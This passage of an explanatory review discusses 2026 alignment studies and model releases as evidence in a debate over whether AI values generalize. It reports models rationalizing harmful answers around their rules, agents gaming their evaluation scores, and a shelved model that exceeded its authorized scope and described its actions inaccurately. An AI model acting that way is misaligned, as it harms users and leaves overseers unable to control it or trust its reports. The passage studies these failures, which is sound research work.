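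Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt can become a trigger for the misalignment it was meant to prevent. Even an instruction with a similar form but the opposite meaning could trigger it. The problem was smaller, but still present, when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. These experiments used fine-tuning on examples, while Anthropic used reinforcement learning, so the rates may not apply to Anthropic's setup.

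*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that later corrective training in Anthropic's study helped only in settings that resembled chat.

### Values under later rewards

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, so values they instil early must survive what later stages reward. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in a close counterpart to CoinRun. Their models had to choose a ship and crew for a trading voyage. The researchers first trained some models on documents, 190 million tokens in all, about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

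The test used voyages on which the charter and profit favoured different crews. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, changed to favour the opposite motive. The table gives the share of test choices that followed the motive from the documents:

| Motive in the documents | All practice examples ambiguous | 2% favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
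| Maximize profit | 92% | 46% |

When the practice examples were ambiguous, the models kept the motive they had learned from the documents, but a handful of clear examples was enough to override it. In CoinRun, changing 2% of the training levels had largely corrected the agent's goal, while here a change of the same size undid the goal the researchers had tried to instil. Pope can take both results as evidence that a little unambiguous data strongly influences what a model pursues. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the instilled motive was shallow and that real training data will contain mistakes.

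In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter after the conflicting examples, about as often as the model that still followed it. In a different language model, reading about the charter raised charter-following choices by 34 points over a control model when practice consisted of worked examples, but by only 8 points when practice used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the more profitable crew anyway. Models could therefore understand and endorse a rule without following it.

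The models also acquired only part of the intended goal, since they did not consistently follow charter rules they had read about but never practised. One model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control that had not read the charter. For another model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught an open model, gpt-oss-20b, a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking one of the rules. In one version, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain language.

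The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of the rewritten test requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. Models that had learned the constitution reached only 60% after 60 steps, but had nearly caught up after 120. When they were also rewarded for following the constitution on other prompts, they changed more slowly still, reaching 65% after 120 steps. The rule against harm does not explain the delay, because a model that had learned the constitution without that rule changed about as slowly.

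In 92% of the harmful answers from models that had learned the constitution, the reasoning included a claim that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%. Carlsmith had worried that an AI might look for the nearest plan that its prohibitions do not cover. These models did something similar, though only after rewards had pushed them towards it.

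Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks, and those with a constitution learned to cheat as well. But on short writing tasks unlike the training, they cheated less than the original model did after the same rewards. After the training on harmful requests, their lying increased only slightly, while the original model's increased more clearly. The rewards therefore overrode the rule they targeted but preserved some of what the models had learned from the constitution. Pope's account predicts that a model will learn what developers reward. Soares would note that a stated value readily gave way when it competed with a reward.

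Later training can also weaken values without opposing them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned their values at different stages of training and were then trained on 60,000 samples from an educational chemistry dataset. All of them did worse on tests of values afterwards, though those that had learned the values from the start still did better than the rest. The success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%. Developers can do this easily, as long as the old examples still cover what the model might do.

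### Good behaviour that spreads

If models can generalise bad behaviour beyond their training examples, they might generalise good behaviour too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training but none of these conversations.

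The model with the new rewards did better on 44 of 53 tests outside its training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health, and the resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on impossible coding tasks.

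A control model had the same conversations but received rewards for general helpfulness rather than good conduct. It showed no significant improvement on the ten tests the researchers chose for the comparison, so the rewards for good conduct, and not the subject matter of the conversations, seem to have caused the change. The model rewarded for good conduct refused more requests, but it still did better on most tests when the researchers compared only answers to requests that neither model had refused.

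The team then fine-tuned the improved model on bad medical advice. Its medical answers got worse, but its scores on three wider alignment tests fell by only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A comparison model's scores fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. But the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, the improved model's smaller drops might come from a large amount of reinforcement learning in general rather than from the rewards for good traits.

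Pope and Turner would hope for this kind of result, because rewarding good conduct in some situations changed the model more broadly in the intended direction. Soares said in advance that a model's good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, and many of these tests consist of questions and answers. But 16 of the 53 tests drew on real use of OpenAI's products, and the model improved on 14 of those, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to do well on artificial tests.

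### Automated repairs

Zack Davis's fictional optimist, Simplicia, argued that developers can correct a model with large numbers of examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave much of this work to AI agents. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed training methods for one failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, reward hacking, power-seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents tried to repair small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

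Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The program combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one test and neglecting another. Fractions of 0.64 and 0.36 on two tests give √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, while 0.9 and 0 give 0.

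For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method that did best on this unseen test. These methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one test, however, the improvement did not generalize. This fits the CoinRun result, where varied training levels helped the agent learn the intended goal.

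The repaired models moved closer to the intended behaviour in unfamiliar tests, as Pope would have expected. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept these results and still object that the failures were already known and could be tested for reliably. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to such failures. They also did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which several of the instilled values described above did not.

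The agents themselves sometimes tried to raise their scores in unintended ways. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score through random variation.

### An upgrade and a shelved release

Small experiments may miss problems that appear in the most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was better than its predecessor at coding, using computers and long tasks, and that Anthropic found no new alignment properties that concerned it. This is a small piece of evidence that abilities can grow without a visible loss of alignment. But Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released, so the upgrade was not the leap in ability that Soares describes.

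OpenAI had a less reassuring result in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Astra tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and reporting its work to the user.

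Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it might continue without asking permission, or use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

Astra may have followed a proxy, finishing the task, at the expense of the intended goal of finishing it within the user's limits. This resembles Soares's fictional OpenMind system, in which lessons that support competence survive and those that restrain it weaken. But OpenAI had not yet established what caused the regression, and the reports give no rates. They also compare one model with its predecessor rather than following one model through a change of conditions.

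Pope could say that OpenAI's training probably rewarded persistence more effectively than restraint, and that better feedback might correct this. OpenAI discovered the problem before release, which gives it a chance to try. Soares would give more weight to the fact that a developer with ample resources made a model more capable and found it less likely to stay within limits.

An outside test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older, less capable OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

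### Tests that people can still check

Soares's prediction is about an AI whose abilities go far beyond its training and its trainers' understanding. Some current models may already surpass most people in particular fields. OpenAI says, for example, that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and devise attacks on secure systems without step-by-step human help. But none of these studies tests a system far more capable than its trainers overall.

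One obstacle is that an experiment needs a person or program that can tell success from failure. Anyone can see whether an agent has reached a coin, and a competent reader can recognize a poisonous recipe. If a far more capable system designed a new drug or an economic policy, its evaluators might not notice a harmful part of the design. They would then record good behaviour even if the system had not kept its intended goal.

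The experimenters also chose how conditions changed, by moving the coin, rewriting the request or supplying a new reward. In Soares's scenario, the AI discovers options that nobody thought to test. A model has little opportunity to do this if its weights are fixed and its task is short, or if its developers can retrain it after every failure.

Researchers can study part of the problem by having a weaker system train a stronger one. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on simulated conversations to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. But the two models were almost equally capable, with scores of 156 and 158 on an index of general ability. Future experiments could use models further apart in ability, but they would still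 need a judge that can recognize when the stronger model has gone wrong.
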